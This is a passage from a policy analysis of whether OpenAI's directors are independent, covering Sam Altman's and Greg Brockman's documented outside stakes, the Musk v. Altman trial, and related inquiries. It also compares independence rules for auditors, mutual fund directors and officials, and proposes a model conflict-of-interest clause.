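Directors are poorly placed to judge one another's independence. Each knows that the colleague under review may soon review them, and that finding against someone can lead to an awkward conversation or a vacant seat. If most directors have investments in technology companies, they also may not see a colleague's large holding in a chip maker as unusual. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI's board might read the independence standard too narrowly, and urged the Attorneys General to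 examine the board's findings rather than rely on the company's assurances.

There is still a reasonable case for letting the board decide. Directors can question a colleague in private about family trusts, loans and business plans, and they know which contracts the company is about to sign. An outside official would need much of the same information and might not understand its importance. Fixed limits also produce unreasonable results. A retired teacher whose daughter received $130,000 in consulting fees from a listed company last year would fail the NYSE's independence test as a director of that company, while Director B could pass. The exchanges have long trusted boards at thousands of companies to make this judgment.

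This argument is weakest when directors hide the facts. In 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused James Craigie, a director of the consumer goods company Church & Dwight, of concealing a close friendship with one of its executives. According to the SEC, Craigie had paid more than $100,000 for the executive to join him on vacations. The company did not know about the friendship and told shareholders that he was independent. Craigie agreed to a $175,000 penalty and a five-year ban from serving as a director or officer of a public company, without admitting or denying the findings.

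The comparison with exchanges also leaves out the rules that constrain a listed company's board. Fixed limits automatically disqualify some directors, federal law requires the company to disclose its findings on independence, and the SEC can punish false statements. OpenAI's board has the discretion to decide which directors are independent without most of these checks.

Courts offer some protection. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the Attorney General agreed not to oppose the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had withheld no important facts. California has also shown that it will sue OpenAI, which it accused in November 2026 of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The reported claims concern public safety and unfair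 business practices, not the independence of directors.

The words "in the determination of the PBC Board" would make a lawsuit over independence harder. OpenAI could argue that a judge should ask only whether the board decided honestly, not whether it was right. The Attorney General could reply that no honest board could overlook a very large stake. Members of the public who disagreed with the board could not enforce the memorandum themselves, because its terms apply only to the parties.

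### What OpenAI has published and what a listing would change

When Not For Private Gain reviewed the public record in early September 2026, OpenAI had not published the standard its board uses to judge independence or confirmed that the three committees existed. Its first annual report on progress toward the mission, due by late October, had not appeared either. The coalition wanted the report to name the independent directors, explain the standard and list each committee's members, but the memorandum requires only an account of progress toward the mission.

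The Foundation must approve any change to the Group's governance guidelines. If the standard appears in those guidelines, the for-profit board cannot weaken it alone. This protection is modest because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the for-profit board and would be approving their own proposal.

A stock market listing would force OpenAI to disclose more about how it decides that directors are independent. The company confidentially filed a prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors, in June 2026, and Mint reports that executives have been considering a listing in 2027. OpenAI would have to make the prospectus public at least 15 days before it began presenting the offering to investors. SEC rules would require OpenAI to name the directors it considers independent and describe the types of relationships the board considered in making that decision. If OpenAI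 used its own definition of independence, it would have to make that definition available too.

The exchange's fixed limits would also apply, unless OpenAI used the exemption for controlled companies. A newly listed company has a year to form an independent majority, though the memorandum already requires OpenAI to have one. Listing would make Delaware's presumption available, so the board's findings would be harder to challenge in court, although the public would have more information about them.

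Some indirect stakes could still go undisclosed. SEC rules require a company to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director has a direct or indirect material interest. But they generally exclude an interest that comes only from owning part of the other company, if the director, the director's close relatives and the disclosing company's other insiders together own less than 10 percent of it. Director B's 5 percent stake in a supplier, worth $1 billion, could fall within that exception.

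## The documented interests at OpenAI

OpenAI is not publicly traded, so it has never had to publish its leaders' outside investments. Most of what the public knows about them comes from a lawsuit and from journalists. Sworn testimony and court exhibits are the strongest evidence. Press reports often rely on unnamed sources, and critics sometimes conclude more than their evidence supports.

In 2025, two watchdog groups, The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, an online archive with a section on conflicts of interest involving OpenAI's chief executive and directors. The archive mostly collects earlier reporting, so each entry is only as reliable as the article it draws on. Not For Private Gain cites the archive as evidence for some of the ties it counts.

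### Altman's early interests

In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate hearing that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. He held no shares in his own name, but he did have a small indirect interest. OpenAI disclosed it that year in a version of *Our structure*, saying that his only interest came through a fund run by Y Combinator, the startup investor he had once led. The fund had made a small investment in OpenAI before he worked there full-time. OpenAI did not say what his share was worth, and the 2019 rule left unclear whether a share held through a fund counted as a stake.

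OpenAI launched the OpenAI Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, using money from Microsoft and other outside investors. Axios reported in February 2024 that Altman, rather than OpenAI, legally owned the fund. OpenAI replied that this had been a quick, temporary way to set up the fund and that Altman had no financial interest in it. An SEC filing that spring showed that control had passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund.

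Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said in a 2024 interview that he had never told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI has confirmed that he owned it but denies that he profited from it. If OpenAI is right, Altman controlled the fund without sharing in its returns. A person who controls a fund can still benefit by steering its money toward startups in which they have invested separately. No published evidence shows that Altman did this. A director questionnaire that covered only shares and profits would not have revealed his control of the fund.

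### Altman's finances and the 2023 removal

When OpenAI's directors removed Altman in November 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but did not mention his investments. According to the *Wall Street Journal* article that Mint republished, some directors felt they knew too little about his startups to understand how he might benefit from deals he pursued for OpenAI. The article does not name its sources for this, and his finances were only one of several subjects on which directors felt he had kept them uninformed.

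In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown of trust between him and the earlier board. It ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development and OpenAI's finances as causes. Those finances are the company's, not Altman's, so the summary is compatible with the *Journal*'s account. OpenAI did not publish the full review.

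Altman's private investments would have been hard for any board to track. He had acquired stakes in hundreds of startups while running Y Combinator, and some of them later made deals with OpenAI. His OpenAI salary was $66,000 in 2024, so his fortune depended almost entirely on other companies. Without a list of those companies, a board could not know when to ask him to recuse himself.

After Altman's return, a new board said it had created an audit committee to review possible conflicts involving directors and officers, including him. It also strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy but did not publish the details. Outsiders therefore do not know whether executives must list every private holding, whether the policy covers spouses' holdings, or whether an executive with a conflict may still negotiate a deal that others approve. Altman partly answered the last question in his 2026 testimony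 in *Musk v. Altman*.

### The holdings disclosed in court

On 12 May 2026, Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a document listing Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms* reports that, as of 31 December 2025, Altman held stakes worth $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-aging drugs. These three stakes total about $2.6 billion, about two-thirds of it in Helion.

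The list also included Cerebras, the management software company Lattice, the device maker Humane, the AI software company Software Applications, and the pharmaceutical company Formation Bio. The ninth company was Reddit, whose shares Altman had sold by the end of 2025.

A court exhibit is strong evidence that Altman owned these stakes, but it does not show that OpenAI gave any of the companies a better deal because of him. The value of some stakes also depends more on OpenAI than that of others. Stripe processes payments for many businesses, so losing OpenAI as a customer would probably change its value only slightly. Helion has no revenue, so a promise from a famous buyer could greatly affect what investors will pay for it.

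A contract's value can be a poor guide to the size of a conflict. Molo asked Altman about a $10 billion computing deal with Cerebras, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million. If the deal had doubled the value of Cerebras, he would have gained another $3.2 million, less than 0.1 percent of his wealth, which Forbes estimated at $4 billion. *OpenAI Report Card* puts the contract at $20 billion and identifies Adam D'Angelo as the other board member with Cerebras shares. The campaign cites material from the lawsuit for D'Angelo's holding but does not give its size.

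Altman had far more at stake in Reddit. His shares were worth more than $600 million on the day Reddit went public in 2024. That May, Reddit and OpenAI agreed to a content partnership. A 5 percent rise in Reddit's share price would have been worth about $30 million to Altman if he still held all of those shares.

Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman testified that OpenAI had decided its board would approve any final terms and that other people had been in the room with him. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

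His answer has some legal force, since Delaware law gives weight to approval by directors who have no interest in a deal. But such approval is a much weaker safeguard than staying out of the matter. A negotiator can decide which demands to press, which concessions to make and when to stop looking for an alternative. By the time the board votes, it may have to choose between that deal and no deal.

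### Helion

Altman testified that he was friends with Helion's founders and first invested in the company in 2015. In 2021 he invested another $375 million, his largest single investment at the time. He said that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. Helion signed its first agreement to supply OpenAI with future energy in 2024. Altman said that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it.

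The larger proposal came in 2026, when, according to Mint, Altman wanted OpenAI to invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion. Investors had valued Helion at $5.4 billion in January 2025. If the $1.7 billion figure for Altman's stake was based on that earlier valuation, the new one would have raised the stake's value to about $11 billion. OpenAI would have risked $500 million on a deal that made its chief executive about $9 billion richer on paper.

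Some employees doubted that Helion's technology would work. Helion had expected that in 2024 its latest machine would produce more electricity than it used, but it missed that deadline. Helion said the machine had reached technical milestones that strengthened the company's confidence. Altman had recused himself from OpenAI's decisions about Helion, and OpenAI turned the investment down.

OpenAI still agreed to a deal that gives it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Helion then sought $250 million from other investors at a valuation of $15 billion. Thrive Capital, a major investor in OpenAI, was due to lead the round. At that valuation, Altman's stake would be worth about $4.7 billion, or $3 billion more than before. These estimates assume that the round closes on those terms and ignore the small reduction in his percentage when Helion issues new shares.

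OpenAI's refusal shows that it can resist such a request, but not that its safeguards protected every part of the decision. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources for most of the details, and outsiders do not know who approved the electricity deal or what other suppliers offered. A right to buy power may cost OpenAI little if Helion never produces any. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 but kept his investment. He wrote that it was difficult to sit on both boards as the companies explored working together at a larger scale.

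A conflict can also involve companies that want something from OpenAI. During Helion's earlier fundraising, Altman asked the Japanese investment group SoftBank to take part while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank invested, and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, personally handled the deal. This account comes from one unnamed person, and nothing in it suggests that SoftBank got better terms from OpenAI in return. But SoftBank had a reason to please Altman, and a policy that covered only OpenAI's own contracts with Helion would not have applied to SoftBank's investment.

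OpenAI agreed to invest in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman helped start. He sits on its board, but his spokesperson said he owns no equity in it. If so, he would not profit directly from OpenAI's investment, although he owes loyalty to both companies and might want a business he helped create to succeed. His interest in Merge Labs is therefore much weaker than his interest in Helion, where he could make billions.

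### Brockman's stakes and his tie to Altman

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has a large direct stake in the company as well as indirect ones. He testified on 4 May 2026 that his direct stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (the headline uses Singapore dollars). A 5 percent fall in OpenAI's value would cost him about $1.5 billion. Brockman no longer sits on the board, so this stake does not affect the count of independent directors, but it does matter to what the directors hear, because executives negotiate contracts and recommend decisions to them.

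Brockman also said that he had a stake in Helion and owned shares in Cerebras, including while OpenAI was discussing whether to buy Cerebras. His most unusual interest was a percentage of Altman's family fund. Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, had written to Musk that Altman gave Brockman this share to compensate him "on the side". Birchall predicted that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam as a result".

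The testimony establishes that Brockman held the share. Birchall's email is weaker evidence of the share's purpose, because Birchall was relaying what Altman had told him and added the prediction about loyalty himself. When Musk's lawyer asked Brockman whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

Brockman's share of the fund makes recusal harder, whatever its purpose. Suppose the fund held $500 million of a supplier's shares and Brockman owned 2 percent of the fund. Under a look-through rule, he would have a $10 million interest in the supplier, even if he had never invested in it himself. If Altman stepped aside from a decision about that supplier, Brockman would be a poor replacement. Brockman already has a similar conflict over Helion because of his own stake in it, whether or not the fund owns any of the company.

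OpenAI's public response to Musk's case focused on his motives. The company said he was driven by a compulsion to control OpenAI, felt bitter about its success after he left, and wanted to help his own AI company. Musk did have a competing interest, which is a good reason to distrust his lawyers' conclusions, but it doesn't affect the value of the holdings that Altman and Brockman acknowledged under oath.

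### The verdict and the inquiries

After a three-week trial, the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, without deciding whether Altman or Brockman had acted improperly. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that the jury's role was only advisory. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed Musk's claims. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* gives the time limits as three years for the charitable trust claims and two years for unjust enrichment.

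OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The finding does not support either side's view of the investments. Musk's central complaint was that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so even a decision on the merits might not have settled whether Altman's outside deals were fair.

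The trial also prompted political inquiries. On 8 May, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman that it was investigating whether nonprofits' money was being used to inflate the value of startups in which their leaders held interests. It set a deadline of 22 May for a briefing on OpenAI's audit committee, all documents about that committee since 2015, and every current and past conflict-of-interest policy for directors and officers. These documents could settle many of the open questions about how OpenAI handles conflicts. The letter adds little evidence, because its account of Altman's interests comes from articles by Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal*.

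Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's documents before the company sold shares to the public. They wrote that Altman's conduct "raises serious legal questions and demands close scrutiny", according to The Indian Express. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated the 2025 agreements, did not join the request. The SEC declined to comment. About a year after those agreements, *OpenAI Report Card* mentioned the two inquiries but reported no finding from either.

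OpenAI's plan to list its shares looked likely to bring more information. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that the company had not chosen a listing date when it filed its draft prospectus in June. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the filing to lead to closer scrutiny of deals with companies Altman had invested in.

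In late September, Altman postponed OpenAI's listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) reported. OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025 and still needs large amounts of money, which it can raise from technology companies, government investment funds and other private investors. These investors may demand information about Altman's interests before they invest, but the public will have to wait for a prospectus, a court case or another leak.

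### Counting the board two ways

Altman, whose interests attract the most attention, was one of the OpenAI Foundation's ten directors in early September 2026. All of them except Zico Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The table counts those nine people first by employment alone, then by employment and the business ties that Not For Private Gain lists.

| Director | Business tie listed | Independent by employment alone | Independent if listed ties count |
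|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Invests in OpenAI's partners and suppliers | No | No |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models | Yes | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major customer | Yes | No |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund | Yes | No |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, a customer | Yes | No |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, a customer | Yes | No |
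| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | None | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | None | Yes | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | None | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The board needs five independent directors. It easily has enough by the official count, but too few by the critics' count. The board made the official count itself, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to say which directors it includes. The critics' count treats every listed tie as disqualifying, although some ties are much stronger than others.

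Taylor's tie is among the strongest. Sierra's main product relies on models like OpenAI's, so it benefits from low prices and early access, and it could lose customers if OpenAI sold a competing service. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that Sierra is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners". Taylor also chairs both boards, which gives him more influence than a director with only a vote. In April, Mint cited unnamed people who said some shareholders had privately suggested him as a possible successor to Altman. Taylor publicly praised Altman's leadership, but if he might get the chief executive's job, he still has a personal interest in whether it becomes vacant.

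D'Angelo is in a similar position, because Quora's Poe gives users access to models from several companies. Cheaper models help Quora, but ChatGPT also competes with Poe for users. His interest could lead him to favor OpenAI's growth on one question and oppose it on another. If he owns Cerebras shares, he also has an interest in one of OpenAI's suppliers, which could matter more or less than his interest in Quora, depending on the size of the holding.

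Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, gains if companies keep paying for data centers, and a large fund may have only a few tenants for each building. Not For Private Gain does not claim that the fund leases anything to OpenAI, so a delay at OpenAI alone might cost the fund nothing if a competitor rented the space. His interest would be strongest in a decision that could slow the whole industry, such as whether OpenAI should support strict limits on training new models.

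The two bankers probably have the weakest ties. Vélez founded Nubank, a digital bank in Latin America, and Vince runs BNY, an American bank more than 240 years old. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) quotes Taylor explaining that their experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses and people. Both banks are important enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. But a bank makes its money from loans, fees and other financial services, and can usually buy AI models from another company.

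Neither Vélez nor Vince has disclosed how much his bank depends on OpenAI, but a rough calculation with invented figures suggests how small such a tie could be. If 0.1 percent of a bank's value depended on OpenAI and a delayed model reduced that part by 10 percent, a hired chief executive with $100 million of the bank's shares would lose $10,000. A founder with $5 billion of shares would lose $500,000, a large sum but only one ten-thousandth of the holding. The example shows why running a large customer usually creates a weaker conflict than owning much of a small supplier.

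If Vélez and Vince count as independent and the other listed ties still disqualify, five of the board's nine directors are independent, a bare majority. OpenAI's compliance with a test based on business ties would then depend on its two weakest cases, and one more disqualifying interest among the five would leave the board without an independent majority. Nobody outside the company can rule out such an interest, because the critics' list covers known business relationships, not complete personal finances. The listed ties may also look less serious once the amounts are known.

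Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September did not change either total, because he joined only the Foundation's board. Ten of that board's eleven members now pass the employment test. If Kolter and Christiano count as independent, five of the eleven pass the stricter test, up from four of ten but still one short of a majority.

### Did these interests change a vote?

No published evidence shows that any of these interests changed the outcome of an OpenAI board vote. Altman's and Brockman's testimony establishes what they owned, and the contracts show that OpenAI dealt with some of the same companies. Those facts justify precautions, but they do not show how a director voted or how the same director would have voted without the investment.

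The publicly known decisions don't all favor the people with something to gain. D'Angelo was one of the four directors who removed Altman in 2023, when Quora was already using OpenAI's models in Poe. His business tie did not make him side with the chief executive, but Poe also competed with ChatGPT, which makes the example hard to interpret. OpenAI later rejected the Helion investment that Altman wanted but agreed to the electricity deal, so its dealings with Helion can be cited as evidence both for and against favoritism.

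OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons for many of these deals. It needs more computing power than any one supplier can easily provide, so it might have signed with Cerebras even if nobody at OpenAI had owned shares in the company. To find out whether private interests influenced a deal, an investigator would need the minutes of the relevant meetings, a record of who left the room, and the offers that OpenAI rejected. OpenAI has published none of these for the Helion, Reddit or Cerebras deals.

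## How a rule against indirect stakes could be written

A rule against holding certain investments would work without proof that an investment had changed a director's vote. OpenAI's critics have asked for directors without such interests, but nobody appears to have published a complete draft of the rule. Auditors, fund directors and government officials already work under rules that could serve as models.

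### What reformers have asked for

In its April 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain asked the Attorneys General to ensure that a majority of OpenAI's board had "no direct or indirect personal interests in OpenAI-profit", meaning the for-profit company. Including indirect interests goes further than OpenAI's 2019 rule, but the letter did not define "indirect". A narrow reading would cover only OpenAI shares that a director held through a fund or trust, while a broad one would include a job at a customer or shares in a supplier. On either reading, nearly half of the directors could keep their interests, because the request applied only to a majority of the board.

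The coalition repeated the request in a follow-up letter from Not For Private Gain (2025) in May 2025, and turned to enforcement once the restructuring was complete. That November, Not For Private Gain said it hoped the Attorneys General would require the Safety and Security Committee to document important decisions as it made them, with evidence that it had considered only the mission. Such records could expose an improper reason for a decision, but a director with a conflict can easily leave that reason out and record an acceptable one.

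*The OpenAI Files* (2025), a watchdog archive, says leaders should be "carefully vetted for integrity and conflicts of interest". The Tech Oversight Project's announcement of the archive, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), called for "robust oversight mechanisms". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, according to *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025). Vetting can find conflicts, but someone still has to decide which ones a director may keep. In August 2025, Encode, an AI policy group, publicized an open letter that asked OpenAI seven questions, including one about the nonprofit directors' possible financial conflicts.

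EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups, has mostly asked regulators to use powers they already have. In early May 2026 it asked California's Attorney General to evaluate whether OpenAI's governance protected the nonprofit's assets against conflicts, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). It also asked for an independent valuation of those assets, which the Economic Security Project says the coalition first requested in an April 2025 petition. Neither request would limit what directors may own.

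Later that month the coalition asked the Attorney General to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip supplier Cerebras, Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. OpenAI had signed the contract about two months after promising California robust conflict-of-interest policies, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The coalition argued that OpenAI leaders' Cerebras shares triggered both the company's disclosure policy and section 5233 of the California Corporations Code. Under section 5233, a charity's board can approve a deal in which a director has a material financial interest only if the other directors know about the interest, the deal is fair, and the charity could not have gotten a better one with reasonable effort.

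Section 5233, like California's limit on paid directors, probably does not apply to a Delaware nonprofit, but its duty to look for a better deal would still be useful in a company's own rule.

In July, coalition members Aguilar and Bracy (2026) urged the SEC, in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, to pause OpenAI's listing or attach conditions until the company disclosed its governance risks. With disclosure, investors would know about a director's indirect stake, but the director could still keep it.

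### Rules for auditors, fund directors and officials

An auditor checks a company's accounts for investors who cannot check them personally. Under Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X, set out in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an auditor with "a direct financial interest or a material indirect financial interest" in a client is not independent. The SEC (1968) used almost the same wording, which it said formally recognized practices that had developed over some time. By contrast, a rule that federal energy regulators adopted for accountants in 1972, now in the Code of Federal Regulations, names only direct financial interests, leaving the same gap as OpenAI's 2019 rule.

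The SEC's rule is stricter when an auditor has more control over an investment. If an auditor helps choose a fund's investments, the rule treats the fund's shares in a client as the auditor's direct investment. It also does this if the fund is not diversified and has at least 20 percent of its investments in the client. But owning up to 5 percent of a diversified fund does not count as a material indirect investment. An AI company could use the same distinction, since a partner who picks data centers has far more influence over a fund than someone saving for retirement.

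The SEC's rule on auditors also covers appearances. Under the version printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew the facts would doubt the auditor's ability to be impartial. When it amended the rule in 2020, the SEC quoted the Supreme Court's view that accurate accounts are not enough if the public doesn't believe them. The public is even less able to check a decision to release an AI model than a company's accounts, because it sees neither the evidence nor the vote.

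An AI company could not simply copy the auditor rule, because the rule's provisions on investments mostly cover different ways of holding a stake in the client itself. A small shareholding in the client's supplier would usually not count, so Director B, who owns 5 percent of a supplier, might satisfy the rule.

Mutual funds offer a better model for deciding which interests are harmful. A fund's directors represent its investors, and one of their main jobs is negotiating fees with the adviser, the firm that manages the money. Section 2(a)(19) of the Investment Company Act (in the U.S. Code under *Definitions; applicability; rulemaking considerations*) defines which directors are "interested persons". A director who knowingly holds any direct or indirect interest in the adviser's shares, however small, is an interested person. Owning shares in the fund itself does not make a director interested,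 because it gives the director the same reason as other investors to want low fees.

Under the U.S. Code, interested persons may fill no more than 60 percent of a fund's board. The SEC can order that a director counts as interested because of a recent material business relationship, so the board does not always make the final decision about who is interested.

The federal conflict-of-interest law for officials, 18 U.S.C. 208, comes closest to covering Director B. Nobody owns shares in the government, so an official's financial conflicts always come through someone else, such as a company bidding for a contract. The law makes it a crime for an executive-branch official to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. It also counts the interests of the official's spouse, minor children, business partners and outside employer,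 and of anyone the official is negotiating with for a job.

Read literally, section 208 could bar almost anyone with a retirement account from decisions about large companies, so the Office of Government Ethics writes exemptions. It has long let officials disregard holdings of any size in diversified mutual funds and up to $15,000 of listed shares in the companies directly involved in a matter. The limit has been $50,000 for funds that concentrate on an affected industry.

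### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration, and no reform group has proposed it. Delaware law lets a corporation set qualifications for its directors in its charter or bylaws, so OpenAI would not need new legislation to adopt a similar clause.

> 1. An independent director may not hold an interest in the company, in a connected business, or in a fund or firm that one of the company's executives controls.
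> 2. A business is connected if it competes with the company in developing AI models. It is also connected if it earns, or could earn under existing contracts, more than 5 percent of its revenue from the company or from products that depend on the company's models, or more than 25 percent from AI developers as a group.
> 3. An interest means shares, options, debt, a share of profits, a job or another board seat, or an offer of any of these. What a fund, trust or firm owns counts as its owners' property, in proportion to their shares.
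> 4. The interests of a spouse or dependent child count as the director's own, except for a job below executive level.
> 5. Diversified public funds do not count if the director has no say over their investments. Other interests outside the company, apart from jobs and board seats, do not count if they total $100,000 or less.
> 6. A new director has 90 days to give up a forbidden interest and must stay out of every decision affecting it until then.
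> 7. A director or executive with an interest in another party to a deal may not propose, negotiate or vote on it. The independent directors may approve the deal only if they know about the interest and have found no better offer after a reasonable search.
> 8. Directors and executives must declare their interests on joining, every year, and within ten days of a change. The company must publish the name of each business and the approximate value of the interest.
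> 9. An outside examiner decides whether directors comply. The examiner may inspect their financial records and forbid any other interest that could compromise their judgment.
> 10. For one year after leaving, a director may not acquire an interest that this clause would have forbidden.
> 11. A director who breaks this clause immediately stops counting as independent and must give up any resulting profit. A director who knowingly hides an interest must leave the board.

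### Who would have to comply

OpenAI Group needs five independent directors out of nine, so up to four could keep their outside businesses under this clause, but those four could not sit on the committees reserved for independent directors. The Foundation would have good reason to apply the ban to the whole Safety and Security Committee, since the 2025 independence test does not cover it.

Altman would not have had to sell his stake in Helion, the fusion company, because he is not an independent director. But paragraph 7 would have stopped him from proposing that OpenAI invest in it. The independent directors would have had to look for a better offer before agreeing to buy Helion's electricity.

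Any ban risks driving away people who understand the industry. Someone who has designed chips for 20 years probably owns shares in chip companies, and most of the largest technology companies would be connected businesses because they develop AI models or sell heavily to companies that do. Selling can also be expensive. If Director B's $1 billion of supplier shares had cost almost nothing, federal tax on the sale could reach about $238 million, at the top rate of 23.8 percent on long-term gains. Federal officials who must sell can postpone this tax by moving the money into government bonds or diversified funds, but company directors cannot, and few people would pay that much for a board seat.

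The best reply is that OpenAI needs only a handful of these directors. Three members of the Group's board had no business tie on the critics' list, and the Foundation found two AI researchers, Kolter and Christiano, for its own board. Experts with large investments could still advise the directors without voting. The objection still partly holds, because the ban would exclude some founders and investors whose judgment would have been valuable. It is weaker for academics, former officials and retired executives, who can often meet the limits by selling some shares.

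### What counts as an interest

The clause measures dependence by revenue because outsiders can check revenue more easily than they can estimate how a decision would affect a company's value. A test based only on current revenue would miss a startup like Helion, which has no revenue, so paragraph 2 also counts what a business could earn under existing contracts.

Paragraph 1 includes executives' funds because of cases like Brockman's share of Altman's family fund. A director with a similar share would have a reason to keep the chief executive happy, even if the fund owned nothing connected to OpenAI. The auditing profession already considers such ties. Its policy group in the United States explains that judging an auditor's independence means considering relationships with the client's managers and directors, as well as with the client itself (CAQ, 2021).

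A limit of $100,000 is higher than the $15,000 exemption for officials, but it keeps the likely conflict small. If the AI company accounted for 30 percent of a supplier's value and a delay reduced that part by 10 percent, a director with $100,000 of the supplier's shares would lose $3,000. Setting the limit as a percentage of a director's wealth would be a mistake, because it would let a billionaire keep millions of dollars in a supplier and would force every director to disclose their total wealth.

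No set of fixed limits can cover every case. Suppose a director owns $1 billion of shares in a power company that earns 4 percent of its revenue from OpenAI and little from other AI developers. The company falls below both revenue limits. If 4 percent of its value also depended on OpenAI, a decision that reduced that part by 10 percent would cost the director $4 million. The examiner's general power in paragraph 9 is meant for such cases. It uses the same broad test as the 2025 agreements, whether an interest "could compromise" a director's judgment, but the examiner applies it instead of the director's colleagues.

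### When stepping aside is enough

Opponents of a ban can argue that a company loses much less through recusal, because it keeps the director's expertise for every other decision. Their argument is good in the case of a bank chief executive whose bank buys OpenAI's software, since that director could sit out the decision on one contract a year without much harm.

The owner of a chip supplier, by contrast, would have to stay out of decisions about computing power, long-term spending and perhaps the timing of new models. US government agencies face the same difficulty. Their officials usually step aside, but an agency can forbid a holding that would keep an official out of matters central to the job, and it normally allows no more than 90 days to sell. The model clause follows this approach, so it allows recusal for narrow conflicts but not for broad ones.

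Some interests are hard to sell within 90 days. Selling shares in a private company may require the company's approval, and a fund may bar a partner from transferring a share of future profits. The director could give the interest to charity or wait to join the board until they find a buyer. A blind trust, in which a trustee makes investment decisions without telling the owner, would not help at first, because the director would still know what had gone into it.

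The one-year limit after a director leaves covers delayed rewards. Without it, a supplier could promise a director shares after a favorable decision and deliver them the week after the director resigned. Under the auditor rule, an accounting firm can similarly lose its independence if a member of its audit team takes a senior financial reporting job at the client too soon, usually within about a year.

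### Checking and enforcing the rule

Private holdings are hard to verify because no public register lists the owners of every startup, and a director might omit a family trust. The examiner could start with documents that other people produce, such as brokerage statements and the annual tax forms on which American partnerships report each partner's share of profits. The examiner could then ask OpenAI's main suppliers whether their investors included any director or director's relative.

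Suppliers' disclosures can also reveal an interest. The Cerebras holdings appeared in the chip company's filings for its stock market listing, and its website named Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo and Sutskever as investors, Russell reported. Such filings may become less informative. According to Aguilar and Bracy, the SEC has proposed requiring less disclosure from companies that list at higher valuations.

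These checks would not uncover a spoken promise of a future job, or shares that a friend held for a director. But a board that judges its own members' independence faces the same problem, usually with less information. Written limits also make dishonesty easier to prove, because a director who declares $100,000 of shares instead of $10 million has made a false statement, while one who says that an investment could not affect their judgment has given an opinion.

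Publishing directors' interests would take away some of their privacy. Senior US officials already give up similar privacy by publicly reporting the value of their assets in broad ranges. The public could judge most conflicts from a range such as $1 million to $5 million, without learning the exact size of anyone's fortune.

A company cannot impose criminal penalties like those for officials, who face up to five years in prison for willfully violating section 208. Its best sanction is to stop counting the director as independent. If OpenAI Group had exactly five independent directors, disqualifying one would put it in breach of its promise to California and Delaware, which gives the company its own reason to find problems early. The SEC puts similar pressure on listed companies, which may need a new audit if their auditor turns out not to be independent.

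Delaware courts might not let a bylaw end a sitting director's term automatically, but the Foundation can replace the Group's directors at any time. Putting the clause into an amended memorandum would let the Attorney General sue if the Foundation refused to remove a director. The examiner would also need protection from dismissal by the chief executive, because without it they would be a weak check on the chief executive's friends.

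### Four test cases

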